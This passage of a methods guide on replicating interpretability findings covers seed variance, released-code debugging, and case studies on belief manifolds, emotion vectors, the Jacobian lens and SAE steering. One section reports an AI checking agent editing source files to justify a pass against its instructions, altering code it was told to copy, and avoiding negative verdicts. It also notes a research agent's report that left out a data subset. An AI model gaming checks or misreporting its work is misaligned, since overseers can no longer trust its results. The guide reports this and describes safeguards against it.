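where V_boot is the bootstrap variance over people and s² is the variance across seeds. The two can be added because every seed was tested on the same people. If each seed also drew new texts, s² would already include the variation from texts, and adding V_boot would count it twice. Another approach is to resample seeds and people together in each bootstrap draw, as *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) does.

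When some conditions have only one trained model, a study can estimate their seed variance from the other conditions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) pools the variance from every condition that has several seeds and applies it to those with one. This assumes that retraining is equally noisy in all conditions, but leaving out seed variance would treat it as zero.

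Variation between training runs often adds more uncertainty than the choice of documents. In November 2026, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* tested whether five SAEs disagreed more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The average distance between the SAEs differed by 0.026 between the two kinds of story. The standard error of this difference was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the seeds, which the study estimated by leaving out one SAE at a time.

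| What the interval covers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Documents, 5 SAEs | 0.023 to 0.030 |
| Seeds, 5 SAEs | 0.016 to 0.037 |
| Documents and seeds, 20 SAEs | 0.022 to 0.031 |

With 20 SAEs, the standard error from seeds fell to 0.0013, below the standard error from documents, so adding more documents would then have helped more than adding more SAEs.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, August 2026) reports three runs of fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The runs differed only in the seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The paper describes training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, apparently comparing the 7.7-point range with a sampling margin of ±3.4 points. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the sampling standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4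 points, is about 2.5 times as large.

Three runs give only a loose estimate of the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs nearly agree and the third is far lower, so the variation may be better described as occasional failures than as a symmetric spread. A cosine may also vary by a different amount than accuracy, since the length of the model's reasoning barely changed across the same three seeds (132 to 152 words).

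### How many seeds to run

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of seeds per implementation that gives a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level:

n ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

With the worked example's standard deviation of 0.03, detecting a difference of 0.08 takes about three seeds, and detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 21. Pairing seeds with a correlation of 0.75 reduces the 21 to between five and six. When the number of seeds is this small, the formula underestimates how many are needed because it ignores the uncertainty in σ, so seven or eight paired seeds would be safer.

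The choice of statistical test can affect how many seeds are needed. All five differences in the worked example favour implementation A, but a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, can't give a p-value below 2/2⁵ = 0.0625 with five pairs. A sixth pair lowers the minimum to 0.031, below the usual 0.05 threshold. Because of this limit, *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* uses agreement across its five seeds only as a consistency check.

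## Tracing a gap with the authors' own code

If two implementations still disagree on the same random draws, the cause is a difference in settings, data or code. A replicator can look for it by comparing intermediate quantities, trying the variants the paper describes, running the authors' released code unchanged, and finally writing to the authors.

### The order of work

Intermediate quantities are everything the pipeline produces between the texts and the final cosine. Once the activations match layer by layer, the quantities left to compare include the number of texts that passed the filter, the accuracy of a probe and the lengths of the vectors. The aim is to find the first one that differs. If the authors saved their outputs at eight stages, three comparisons are enough, because each one halves the number of stages where the error could be.

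Most papers report only a few summary figures, and matching one of them is weak evidence that a replication matches the original. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, compared two directions whose scores correlated at 0.75, although the cosine between the directions was only 0.05.

The next step is to list every option the paper mentions or leaves open and rerun the analysis with each. A long list makes a chance match likely. If each of 40 wrong variants independently has a 5% chance of landing within 0.02 of the published cosine, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A matching variant should therefore also reproduce a second published figure that was not used in the search.

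The replicator should run a fresh copy of the released code with the authors' data and package versions, and leave even obvious bugs alone until the unchanged version has produced a number. If the code takes only a few minutes, it makes sense to run it before a long search through variants.

| Result of the released code | Where the difference probably lies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The published value | Between the authors' program and the replicator's | Replace one component of the released code at a time until the result changes |
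| The replicator's value | Between the released code and the run behind the paper | Try older versions of the code, then ask the authors for saved outputs |
| A third value | Software or data versions, or several differences at once | Rebuild the original environment and compare intermediate quantities again |

Authors can most easily answer a message that names the code version and the exact command, lists what matches and what doesn't, and asks for one specific file.

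### Belief manifolds in Llama 3.2

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied how Llama 3.2 represents the mean and spread of a list of numbers. They gave the model integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one closely followed that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve, which they call a belief manifold.

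At each layer, they trained a linear classifier, with one probe vector per mean, to distinguish nine means spaced 50 apart. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15, the last layer. To test whether the vectors change smoothly with the mean, they blended the vectors for the means on either side of a given mean, such as 300 and 400, and computed the cosine between the blend and the trained vector for the mean in the middle, 350.

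In May 2026 an independent researcher repeated the study on the 1-billion-parameter model and reproduced most of the results. The activations formed similar curves, and when the mean of the numbers suddenly changed, the model's predicted mean adjusted faster than its predicted spread. Steering in a straight line from one mean to another widened the predicted distribution, while steering along the curve kept its width roughly constant.

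The interpolation cosines were the exception. They were well below the published ones, and the replicator judged that neither seed variation nor a minor coding detail could explain so large a gap. The results differ only in the size of the effect. In this model's 2,048 dimensions, random vectors have cosines of about ±0.02, so a cosine can be far below the published value and still well above chance.

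The replicator then tried the variants in the paper's appendix:

- one classifier for all nine means, or a separate classifier for each
- raw weights, or weights centred across the means
- with or without a bias term
- layer 14 or layer 15
- a single seed, or an average over five seeds
- linear, geodesic, kernel or eigenbasis interpolation

Combining all of these gives 128 configurations, and the replicator also varied the regularisation strength in the kernel method. Nothing the replicator tried reached the published cosines. The closest was eigenbasis interpolation restricted to the three main axes of variation among the probe vectors. Picking the best of many results favours a high value, so the remaining shortfall is hard to attribute to bad luck.

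The five-seed average also tests whether leftover random starting weights caused the gap. Suppose fully fitted probes would give an interpolation cosine of 0.92, with cosines of 0.8 between neighbouring vectors and 0.5 between vectors two steps apart. If random starting weights still make up half of each vector's squared length, the interpolation cosine drops to 0.51, and averaging five seeds would raise it to 0.79. The search should have shown an increase this large.

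Finally, the replicator ran the authors' released code from start to finish and got cosines in the same low range. The code's probes were essentially identical to the replicator's own, with nearly the published accuracy and the published share of variance in the top three axes. The released code, as the replicator ran it, therefore does not reproduce the published cosines. The replicator's best guess is that part of the pipeline is missing from the repository.

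### Calculating the interpolation cosine

The cosines between the probe vectors themselves can narrow the search further. Let a and b be the unit vectors for 300 and 400, and t the trained vector for 350. Linear interpolation takes the average of a and b, so its cosine with t is

(a · t + b · t) / √(2 + 2 a · b)

The interpolation cosine depends only on t's cosine with each neighbour and the neighbours' cosine with each other. If t has a cosine of 0.5 with each neighbour, and the neighbours have a cosine of 0.1 with each other, the interpolation cosine is 1/√2.2 = 0.67.

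Two of the other three schemes give exactly the same result at the midpoint. Geodesic interpolation, which follows the arc between a and b, also weights them equally there. The kernel method in the appendix uses the weights

G⁻¹ × ½(column 300 of G + column 400 of G)

where G is the matrix of cosines between all the probe vectors. Multiplying G⁻¹ by a column of G gives 1 in that column's position and 0 everywhere else. The weights are therefore ½ for 300, ½ for 400 and 0 for the rest, as in linear interpolation. Only a regularised kernel or the eigenbasis method can give a different answer, so the search covered fewer distinct possibilities than 128.

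The formula in the appendix does not exclude the target vector t from G, so with strong regularisation t receives some weight in its own prediction. If G contains only the three vectors in the example, the cosine rises from 0.67 to as much as 0.87. Removing t from G first avoids this.

The choice of layer could matter too. The caption for the published interpolation results does not specify a layer, but the adjacent transfer results come from layer 0. The replicator searched only layers 14 and 15. Sarfati and colleagues say that the probe vectors occupy fewer dimensions in earlier layers, which might make them easier to interpolate. Running the interpolation at all 16 layers would test this.

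The most useful file to request from the authors is the matrix G behind the published figure, which for nine probe vectors contains only 36 different cosines. If the formula turns these cosines into the published values, the authors' probes differ from the replicator's. If it gives the replicator's lower values, the difference comes from the interpolation step or the figure. The matching share of variance in the top three axes cannot distinguish these cases, because shuffling the nine means would destroy any smooth order but leave that share unchanged.

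Peronnet also replicated the study in an interactive notebook, *The Shape of Beliefs*, and likewise found the paper unclear about some settings. The notebook covers the probes and the steering but does not report interpolation cosines, so it cannot resolve the discrepancy.

### A result that depended on the optimiser

The same replication found a problem with a result that it did reproduce. Sarfati and colleagues report that the number of dimensions the probe vectors occupy rises from layer to layer and then drops at the last one. They note that earlier work had found similar last-layer anomalies without fully explaining them.

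The replicator got the same drop with AdamW, which they identify as the original optimiser. The paper mentions weight decay but does not name the optimiser. The drop disappeared with L-BFGS, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature to converge more precisely. The top three axes held a large share of the variance at every layer, including the last.

Unfinished fitting is one possible reason for the gap. Suppose nine probe vectors, when fully fitted, lie in a three-dimensional space, so three axes account for all their variance. If leftover random weights make up half of each vector's squared length, the top three axes account for only about 67% of the variance, and the vectors seem to occupy more than three dimensions. A layer where fitting converges faster would then show an apparent drop in dimensionality.

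The penalty on large weights may also contribute to the drop. AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight but applies weight decay outside that adjustment, so its decay differs from an ordinary ridge penalty. The replicator found that standardising the activations before fitting with L-BFGS partly restored the drop, which suggests that the balance between penalty and data matters. Running AdamW for several times as long would help separate the two explanations, since a smaller drop would mean that the original fit was unfinished.

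The L-BFGS result shows that this measure of dimensionality depends on how the probes are fitted. It does not show that the last layer resembles the others, and it has no bearing on anomalies that other researchers measured without probes. Scikit-learn's logistic regression uses L-BFGS by default, so someone using it could fail to reproduce the anomaly without deciding to change the optimiser.

### Two errors in the LoRe code

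The discrepancy in LoRe, the method for fitting reward models to individual users, has a known cause. Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's public code as a baseline and found two errors in it. One was the formatting bug that made each rejected answer identifiable from its punctuation.

The other error concerned the reward head, the vector that turns an activation into a score. The code loaded the reward model with a class meant for the language model alone, which has no reward head, so the head's weights were lost. The code then took the last linear layer, which belonged to the MLP in the final block, and used one column of it as the reward direction. The column had 4,096 entries, the same number as the real head, so the code ran without crashing.

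Measuring accuracy on held-out preference pairs would have quickly exposed the wrong vector. On Community Alignment, the real head picks the preferred response in about 64% of held-out pairs, while an arbitrary direction should do so in about 50%. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the two are easy to tell apart. The same test works for any direction loaded from a file if its accuracy on some task is known.

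The wrong head gave a false baseline for judging whether LoRe improved on the original reward model. It also misdirected the code's optional penalty, which pulls LoRe's directions towards the head. Setting the penalty's strength to zero recovers the objective in the LoRe paper, so the wrong head should not affect a fit of the published method.

The formatting bug mattered much more, and it is the one LoRe's authors linked to their higher published figures. Eldagla and colleagues fixed it and also removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns. These turns had no rejected answer, and the old code had represented them as a pair of empty brackets. Held-out accuracy then fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, and LoRe only matched the original reward model instead of beating it.

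The two cases needed different checks. Running the belief-manifold study's released code was informative because it did not reproduce the published cosines. Rerunning LoRe's code would only have repeated the bug, so the replicators had to read the code and inspect its inputs.

### What AI agents find and miss

AI agents can now take on much of this work. *The Story is Not the Science*, from February 2026, presents MechEvalAgent, a system built on Claude Code that checks interpretability projects by running their code. One agent repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the results. The researchers tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by an AI research agent and 10 by humans.

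The reported correlation of 0.66, which MechEvalAgent measured as 0.72, came from an AI-produced project on how a model completes three-letter acronyms. The values differed because a single line of the research agent's code limited the calculation to the first 20 examples, while MechEvalAgent used the whole data set. The agent did not mention this limit in its report, and the project's human reviewer had found no problem.

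The gap appeared in all three evaluation runs, but it could still come from sampling. If the figure is an ordinary correlation across 20 independent examples, its 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. Repeating the evaluation could not reveal sampling error because the original 20 examples never changed. The report should have disclosed the subset, but a gap of this size is unremarkable with so few examples.

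Across the 30 projects, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, plus 51 that they missed. Most of the additional problems concerned reproducibility and generalisation, which take people a long time to check. Human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually needed less than half an hour for AI-produced projects and about an hour for human-produced ones.

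These counts probably favour the system somewhat. The researchers counted a project as failing a check if any of the three runs failed it, which increases the number of reported problems. Only one person reviewed each project, and all three reviewers had co-written the paper. When the researchers counted a failure only if at least two runs found it, the system's agreement with the reviewers rose from just over 80% to 89.4%.

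When the system had no access to the code, or wasn't allowed to run it, agreement with the reviewers fell to about 45% on average. The system found that one repository by human researchers lacked the code for training probes and testing robustness, although the paper reported results from both. Gaps like this make the replicator's guess about the belief-manifold repository plausible.

Running the code also showed that a reviewer had been wrong to criticise one project for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The code loaded that model only as a fallback, when the intended one failed to load. Such a fallback can turn a reproduction into a replication on a new model without anyone noticing, so a program should print the name of the model it actually loaded.

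Finding the 20 problems that only people caught often required judgement about what a number meant. In a project on multilingual instructions, for example, the report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 for the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone.

MechEvalAgent also made mistakes that could hide a discrepancy. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to avoid negative verdicts. The researchers then restricted its file access and tracked every change with version control. Anyone who asks an agent to run released code unchanged should take the same precautions and compare the files before and after the run.

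In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers but withheld the papers and their code. Each system had to design and run its own test of each claim. Three human experts and two language models then scored the work on data use, experimental design, execution and analysis.

The human experts gave Mechanist, the team's own system, between 83% and 92% on the four criteria, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 points above an earlier system called AI Scientist. These scores, including the 92% for execution, measure how reliable the work was, not how often the results matched the papers.

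The systems were not given the original recipes, so even an experiment run without error might use a different layer, prompt set or type of direction. This kind of test can therefore support or weaken a general claim, but it cannot show why a particular cosine differs from the original.

One claim in the comparison involved steering with Recursive Feature Machines, a method that finds directions from a predictor's gradients. Mechanist used this method, but Claude Code substituted contrastive activation addition, which uses a difference in means. The result of such a substitution could be mistaken for a failed replication. Wang and colleagues also found that many AI Scientist runs used up their budget dealing with missing packages and unusual file layouts, and ended with only a minimal version of the experiment.

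An agent's final report might not mention changes to the method, model, data set or number of examples. A replicator should have the agent log these directly from the running program, and compare the log with the paper before looking at the cosine.

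## Repeating a result on a different model

When a model is closed and its developer has released neither the code nor the texts, a replicator can't trace a gap through the original pipeline. The only option is to run the published recipe on another model. The model, the code and usually the texts then change together:

gap = effect of the model + effect of the code + effect of the texts + noise on both sides

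A single comparison can't separate these terms. If the results agree, the finding probably holds for more than one model, unless something the two studies share produced the agreement. The original result may still be correct for its own model even when the second study disagrees with it.

### Emotion vectors outside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, twelve for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics. For each story, the researchers averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then averaged over each emotion's stories, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the main axes of variation found in emotionally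 neutral texts.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then gave the axis along which the 171 vectors vary most and the perpendicular axis with the next most variation. Positions on the first axis correlated with valence, or pleasantness (r = 0.81), and positions on the second with arousal, or intensity (r = 0.66). Both correlations were calculated from the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 set of human ratings.

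*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the closest replication. Hollowell had the same Claude model write new stories from the original prompt, then passed them through Gemma-2-27B, a base model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) covers two smaller chat models and searches every recorded layer. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and concentrates on whether the vectors influence the model's preferences. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares 21 emotions across twelve models.

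| Model | Layer | Texts | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About two-thirds deep | 205,200 stories by Claude | Not stated | Valence 0.81, arousal 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | 31 of 46, fixed in advance | 205,200 new stories by Claude | bf16 | Valence 0.72, arousal 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Best of 31, separately for each figure | 1,539 stories by Gemma-4-E4B | Not stated | Valence 0.76, arousal 0.45 |
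| Gemma-4-E4B | Best of 40, separately for each figure | 1,539 stories by Gemma-4-E4B | Not stated | Valence 0.83, arousal 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 of 32 | 205,200 new stories | Not stated | Most criteria met, but steering had the opposite sign |
| Twelve models, 1B to 8B | Chosen from the vectors alone | Fixed passages for 21 emotions | fp16 | Correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between the geometries of five model families |

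Hollowell's correlation of 0.72 for valence has a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.85, which includes the original 0.81. On Fisher's scale the two correlations differ by 0.22, about one standard error if the two studies' errors are independent. But the errors are probably correlated, because both studies used the same 45 emotions and ratings. A paired comparison would account for this and might detect a difference that this one misses, but it requires Claude's position for each emotion, which readers could estimate from the published scatter plot. Anthropic could make a much stronger test possible without releasing the model by publishing all 14,535 cosines between the 171 vectors.

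The arousal figures, 0.67 and 0.66, are almost identical, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because the match appeared only in later layers and with all 171 emotions. When Hollowell refitted the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Using fewer emotions probably explains an apparent conflict with a study of 27 emotions in three chat models, in which no single axis correlated with arousal above 0.54. Researchers can find the cause of a disagreement by applying another study's settings to their own model, even when nobody can rerun the other study.

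The correlation also depends on the choice of human ratings. Hollowell compared the same Gemma axis with three sets of arousal ratings and found correlations of 0.67, 0.64 and 0.50.

Hollowell also sorted the emotions into ten clusters and compared the clusters with Claude's using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement. The index averaged 0.660 over 50 seeds. Clustering the same Gemma vectors with two different seeds gave an index of only 0.686, so nearly all the disagreement with Claude's clusters could come from randomness in the clustering.

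### Separating the model from the texts

Van der Ben and colleagues had each of their two models write a set of stories, then passed both sets through both models. The best correlations over all layers were:

| | Apertus stories | Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Valence, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Arousal, Apertus-8B | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Arousal, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.20 | 0.43 |

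For valence, changing the model shifts the correlation by 0.07 and changing the texts shifts it by 0.04. For arousal, changing the model makes almost no difference, while changing the texts shifts the correlation by 0.22 to 0.24. Someone who had tested only Apertus-8B on its own stories might have concluded that the model barely represents arousal. The Apertus stories were also longer, averaging 215 words against 144, so the effect may come from length rather than from how each model writes about emotion.

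### How much the best layer inflates agreement

The original study used a layer about two-thirds deep, while the figures of 0.76 and 0.83 are peaks over all layers. The per-layer results that van der Ben and colleagues published make it possible to compare the two approaches:

| Model and texts | Valence at best layer | Valence at two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, Claude stories | 0.75 | 0.72 |
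| Apertus-8B, Apertus stories | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Apertus-8B, Gemma stories | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus stories | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma stories | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Chance explains little of this. If valence were unrelated to the first axis at every layer, correlations over about 160 emotions would have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the largest absolute value among 40 independent correlations would average about 0.19, far below the observed peaks. In Apertus-8B with Gemma stories, the correlation also stays between 0.75 and 0.76 from layer 23 to layer 31, so picking the best of those layers raises the correlation by less than 0.01.

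The larger problem is that the peak shows only that valence dominates the first axis at some depth in each model, which may not be the depth that the original study used. At that depth, Gemma-4-E4B would have looked like a failed replication.

The extraction method may have caused part of the difference between layers. The paper describes averaging over each story's tokens and doesn't mention starting at the 50th. If the average included the first token, a very large activation there could make the first axis mostly reflect story length, which ranges from 65 to 665 words in the Apertus set. In Apertus-8B on its own stories, the valence correlation stays at 0.015 from layer 2 to layer 8, as expected if one unchanging quantity dominated those layers. Hollowell, who started at the 50th token, found correlations of about 0.45 to 0.55 in Gemma-2-27B's early layers. Rerunning the Apertus extraction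 from the 50th token would test this explanation.

### When shared texts produce the agreement

Two models given the same stories may agree because of the words in the stories. To measure this, Hollowell repeated the extraction with Gemma's token embeddings, before the model had done any processing. The first axis already correlated with valence at 0.48, though the correlation for arousal was only 0.18. The cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31.

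These values are a better baseline than zero for judging agreement between models. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple embedding model to show similar structure, and they treat the geometry as a sanity check on the vectors.

The same baseline would help interpret Jeong's correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, because all twelve models read the same passages. Jeong avoided one source of bias by choosing each model's layer without looking at human ratings or the other models. For each model, Jeong chose the layer where the 21 centred vectors had the lowest average cosine. However, centring fixes that average at −0.05 for vectors of equal length, so this rule may favour layers with similar vector lengths over layers with well-separated emotions.

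Jeong's comparison of extraction methods is the more useful result for replicators. One method recorded activations while the model read prepared passages, and the other while it wrote its own text. The geometries from the two methods correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Varying eight settings of the writing method, including the layer, the token position and the chat template, lowered the correlation to 0.02–0.03. Two methods applied to one model agreed much less than two models did under one method, so a replicator who finds a large gap has reason to suspect the method before the model.

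In Jeong's test, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights gave correlations of 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama, whereas Bhandari and Wade's steering vectors barely changed at 8-bit. Much of the difference probably comes from wording, because each version of the model wrote its own texts in Jeong's test, while Bhandari and Wade used the same texts at both precisions.

### A reversed steering effect

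Sofroniew and colleagues also asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then steered the model with 35 emotion vectors while it read half of the activities. Steering with a vector tended to raise the scores more when the vector's activation correlated more strongly with Claude's preferences (r = 0.85).

In Hong's reproduction, the steering correlation was −0.96, and only 3 of the 35 vectors moved the scores in the expected direction. The write-up's summary lists nine of eleven criteria as met, but its table shows ten passes. One of those passes is the steering correlation, because the criterion uses only its absolute value. A criterion for replicating a causal effect should include the sign.

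Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, arguing that positive emotions made the model reject harmful activities more than they made it favor helpful ones. But in Hong's earlier, smaller run on the same model, all ten vectors had the expected sign. The model's safety training was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the change on its own.

Differences in the code are at least as likely an explanation. Hong steered at layer 21 only, whereas the original steered across several middle layers. By layer 21, attention may already have copied most of the relevant information from the activity descriptions to later tokens, which would also explain why steering towards "content" moved the scores by only −4.6 points, against +212 for "blissful" in Claude. The write-up also plots "cosine similarities" from −1.5 to 2.0, although a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. The code probably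 doesn't divide by the length of the activation. That mistake would not reverse a sign, but it is a reason to check the rest of the pipeline. Testing the smaller run's ten vectors with the newer steering code would show whether the vectors or the steering changed.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

The logit lens reads an intermediate activation h as if it came from the last layer, by applying the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, first multiplies h by a matrix J:

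logit lens: scores = W × norm(h)

Jacobian lens: scores = W × norm(Jh)

J is the average derivative of the final layer's activations, at the same token and later ones, with respect to h. It estimates how a small change in h would affect the model's subsequent output. Anthropic used it on Claude to find words that the model was reasoning with but had not written. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page gives an example from Qwen, an open model. The model correctly answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the top word in the lens is "spiders".

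An independent researcher rewrote the method for GPT-2 and checked it in two ways. With J set to the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens should reduce to the logit lens, and the two outputs were identical. The researcher then changed the activations slightly and compared the network's response with the computed derivative. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, and the two practically tied at the remaining layer. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave that token a median rank in the thousands at early layers, compared with 1 to 43 for the logit lens.

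Anthropic fitted its lens on about 1,000 sequences, and the researcher used 30. Refitting on 150 sequences barely changed the result, so too little data is probably not the main cause of the discrepancy.

Another setting mattered far more. Leaving out the first 16 or 32 tokens of each sequence when fitting J changed the average of the early layers' median ranks as follows:

| Tokens skipped | Median rank, early layers |
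|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

Each step cut the rank by a factor of more than four, with no sign of levelling off, so the obvious next test is to try skipping 48 and 64 tokens. The two implementation checks could not have detected this sensitivity because they cover the readout and the individual derivatives, and the choice of tokens affects only how the code averages those derivatives into J.

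The researcher also found that keeping only the largest 1% of J's entries made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but this success was misleading. Across all 60 prompts, the lens's top choice was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can get a good median rank by predicting them regardless of the input.

These results limit where the Jacobian lens works, but they don't refute Anthropic's claim that it finds concepts Claude may use later. The logit lens is naturally suited to predicting the next token, and earlier work had found it unusually good on GPT-2. A second test came closer to testing Anthropic's claim by scoring the tokens one to five places ahead. The Jacobian lens was again worse, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small, which means it gave the correct tokens thousands of times less probability.

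In GPT-2 medium the deficit was 5.0 to 7.3 nats, smaller than in GPT-2 small at all five distances. The researcher nevertheless concluded that the deficit grows with model size, because it increased with distance in GPT-2 medium. Two models with at most 355 million parameters can't establish a trend in either direction. Neither test measured whether the lens finds hidden reasoning steps, and models this small may not have many to find.

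### Other tests of the lens

Results on larger open models are more favourable but mostly concern other properties. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that, in every model it tested, the lens's directions affect the output more consistently across contexts and token distances than random directions do.

An outside reviewer repeated some of Anthropic's interventions on Qwen 3.6 27B. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the hidden step in the middle layers changed the answer more often than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model computes the hidden step first. On some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps worked about equally well.

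Another researcher used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. The difference fell short of the margin the researcher had set in advance.

For *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent run a series of lens experiments and write them up. The reported CKA scores are a useful reference point for replicators. CKA measures similarity by comparing the relations among vectors, so it ignores rotations, and identical geometry scores 1. Two independent fits of the lens on the same model scored about 0.997, while fits on different models scored 0.5 to 0.7.

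Someone writing new lens code can test the averaging step as well as the derivatives by comparing their lens with a published one. Neuronpedia offers the lens for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. If a replicator fits the lens to one of these models on the same kind of texts and its CKA with the published version is near 0.6, the fitting code or its settings probably differ. *JLence*, a from-scratch reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, relies on three exact checks and a finite-difference test accurate to 1–2%, and could add this comparison.

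Elie's experiments also show how a choice made in fitting can create a finding. With 128-token texts, a nudge at one middle layer of a Qwen model had 56% as much effect on the output 96 tokens later as it had 12 tokens later. With 4,096-token texts, it had 26% as much.

Theory gives two further reasons for caution. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest derivatives concentrate at particular token positions, which may be why skipping early tokens helped so much in GPT-2. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that J also includes the model's response to nudges in directions its activations never take on ordinary text. Two models can process ordinary text in the same way and produce identical outputs but respond differently to such nudges, so their lenses can disagree.

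### Sparse autoencoder features on Llama 3.1

In earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic researchers claimed that SAEs find interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. In one demonstration, the model was asked how to get to a nearby shop and advised walking. After the researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation, it advised walking across a bridge.

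Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (January 2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested both claims with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results, finding interpretable features and steering the model with them. But steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Some features activated in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

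The successes support the claim that steering with features is possible in more than one model. The failures count against the stronger claim that it works reliably wherever someone applies it, which is what matters for using features as a safety tool. They are weaker evidence about how reliable steering was in Claude 3 Sonnet, because Ronge and colleagues had no access to that model and had to assume that similar models learn similar features. Anthropic's largest SAE also had about 34 million features, so a concept with its own feature there might share one with related concepts in a smaller SAE.

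A feature that performs poorly may be specific to one SAE, since many features change with the seed used to train the SAE, even on the same model. A replicator should repeat the test with the matching feature from a second SAE on that model before attributing fragile steering to Llama or to SAEs in general.

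## Deciding whether a discrepancy is real

When a replicated cosine differs from the published one, the replicator has to decide separately whether the gap exceeds run-to-run variation, what caused it, and whether it changes the paper's conclusion. In Gemma-3-4B, two measurements of how far negation directions agree across languages differed widely because of one outlier coordinate, but both showed agreement far above chance. Fixing the bug in LoRe's code, however, removed the method's whole advantage. The cause of the belief-manifold gap is still unknown.

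Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 measures of whether a replication agrees with the original, each addressing a different question. Readers therefore learn very little from a write-up that reports only that a result "failed to replicate".

### One published number without an error bar

Many papers report a single cosine from a single run. A replicator can't measure the spread of the original runs, but can calculate where one more run of their own would probably fall. With k runs, a mean m and a standard deviation s, the 95% prediction interval for a new run is

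m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of the new run, and 1/k accounts for the uncertainty in the replicator's mean. The formula is a special case of one that Spence and Stanley (2016) derive in *Prediction Interval*. If the published figure is an average over n runs, 1/n replaces the 1.

Suppose a replicator's runs average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the paper reports 0.62. Whether the two are compatible depends on the number of runs:

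| Replicator's runs | Half-width of the interval | In units of s | Is 0.62 inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.09 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.08 | 2.6 | No, narrowly |
| 10 | 0.07 | 2.4 | No |
| 20 | 0.06 | 2.1 | No |
| Unlimited | 0.06 | 2.0 | No |

In the crossed design, five paired runs of each program were enough to establish a difference of 0.08. If the original group had published only one of its five runs, five runs by the replicator would not have been enough to tell whether the difference was real.

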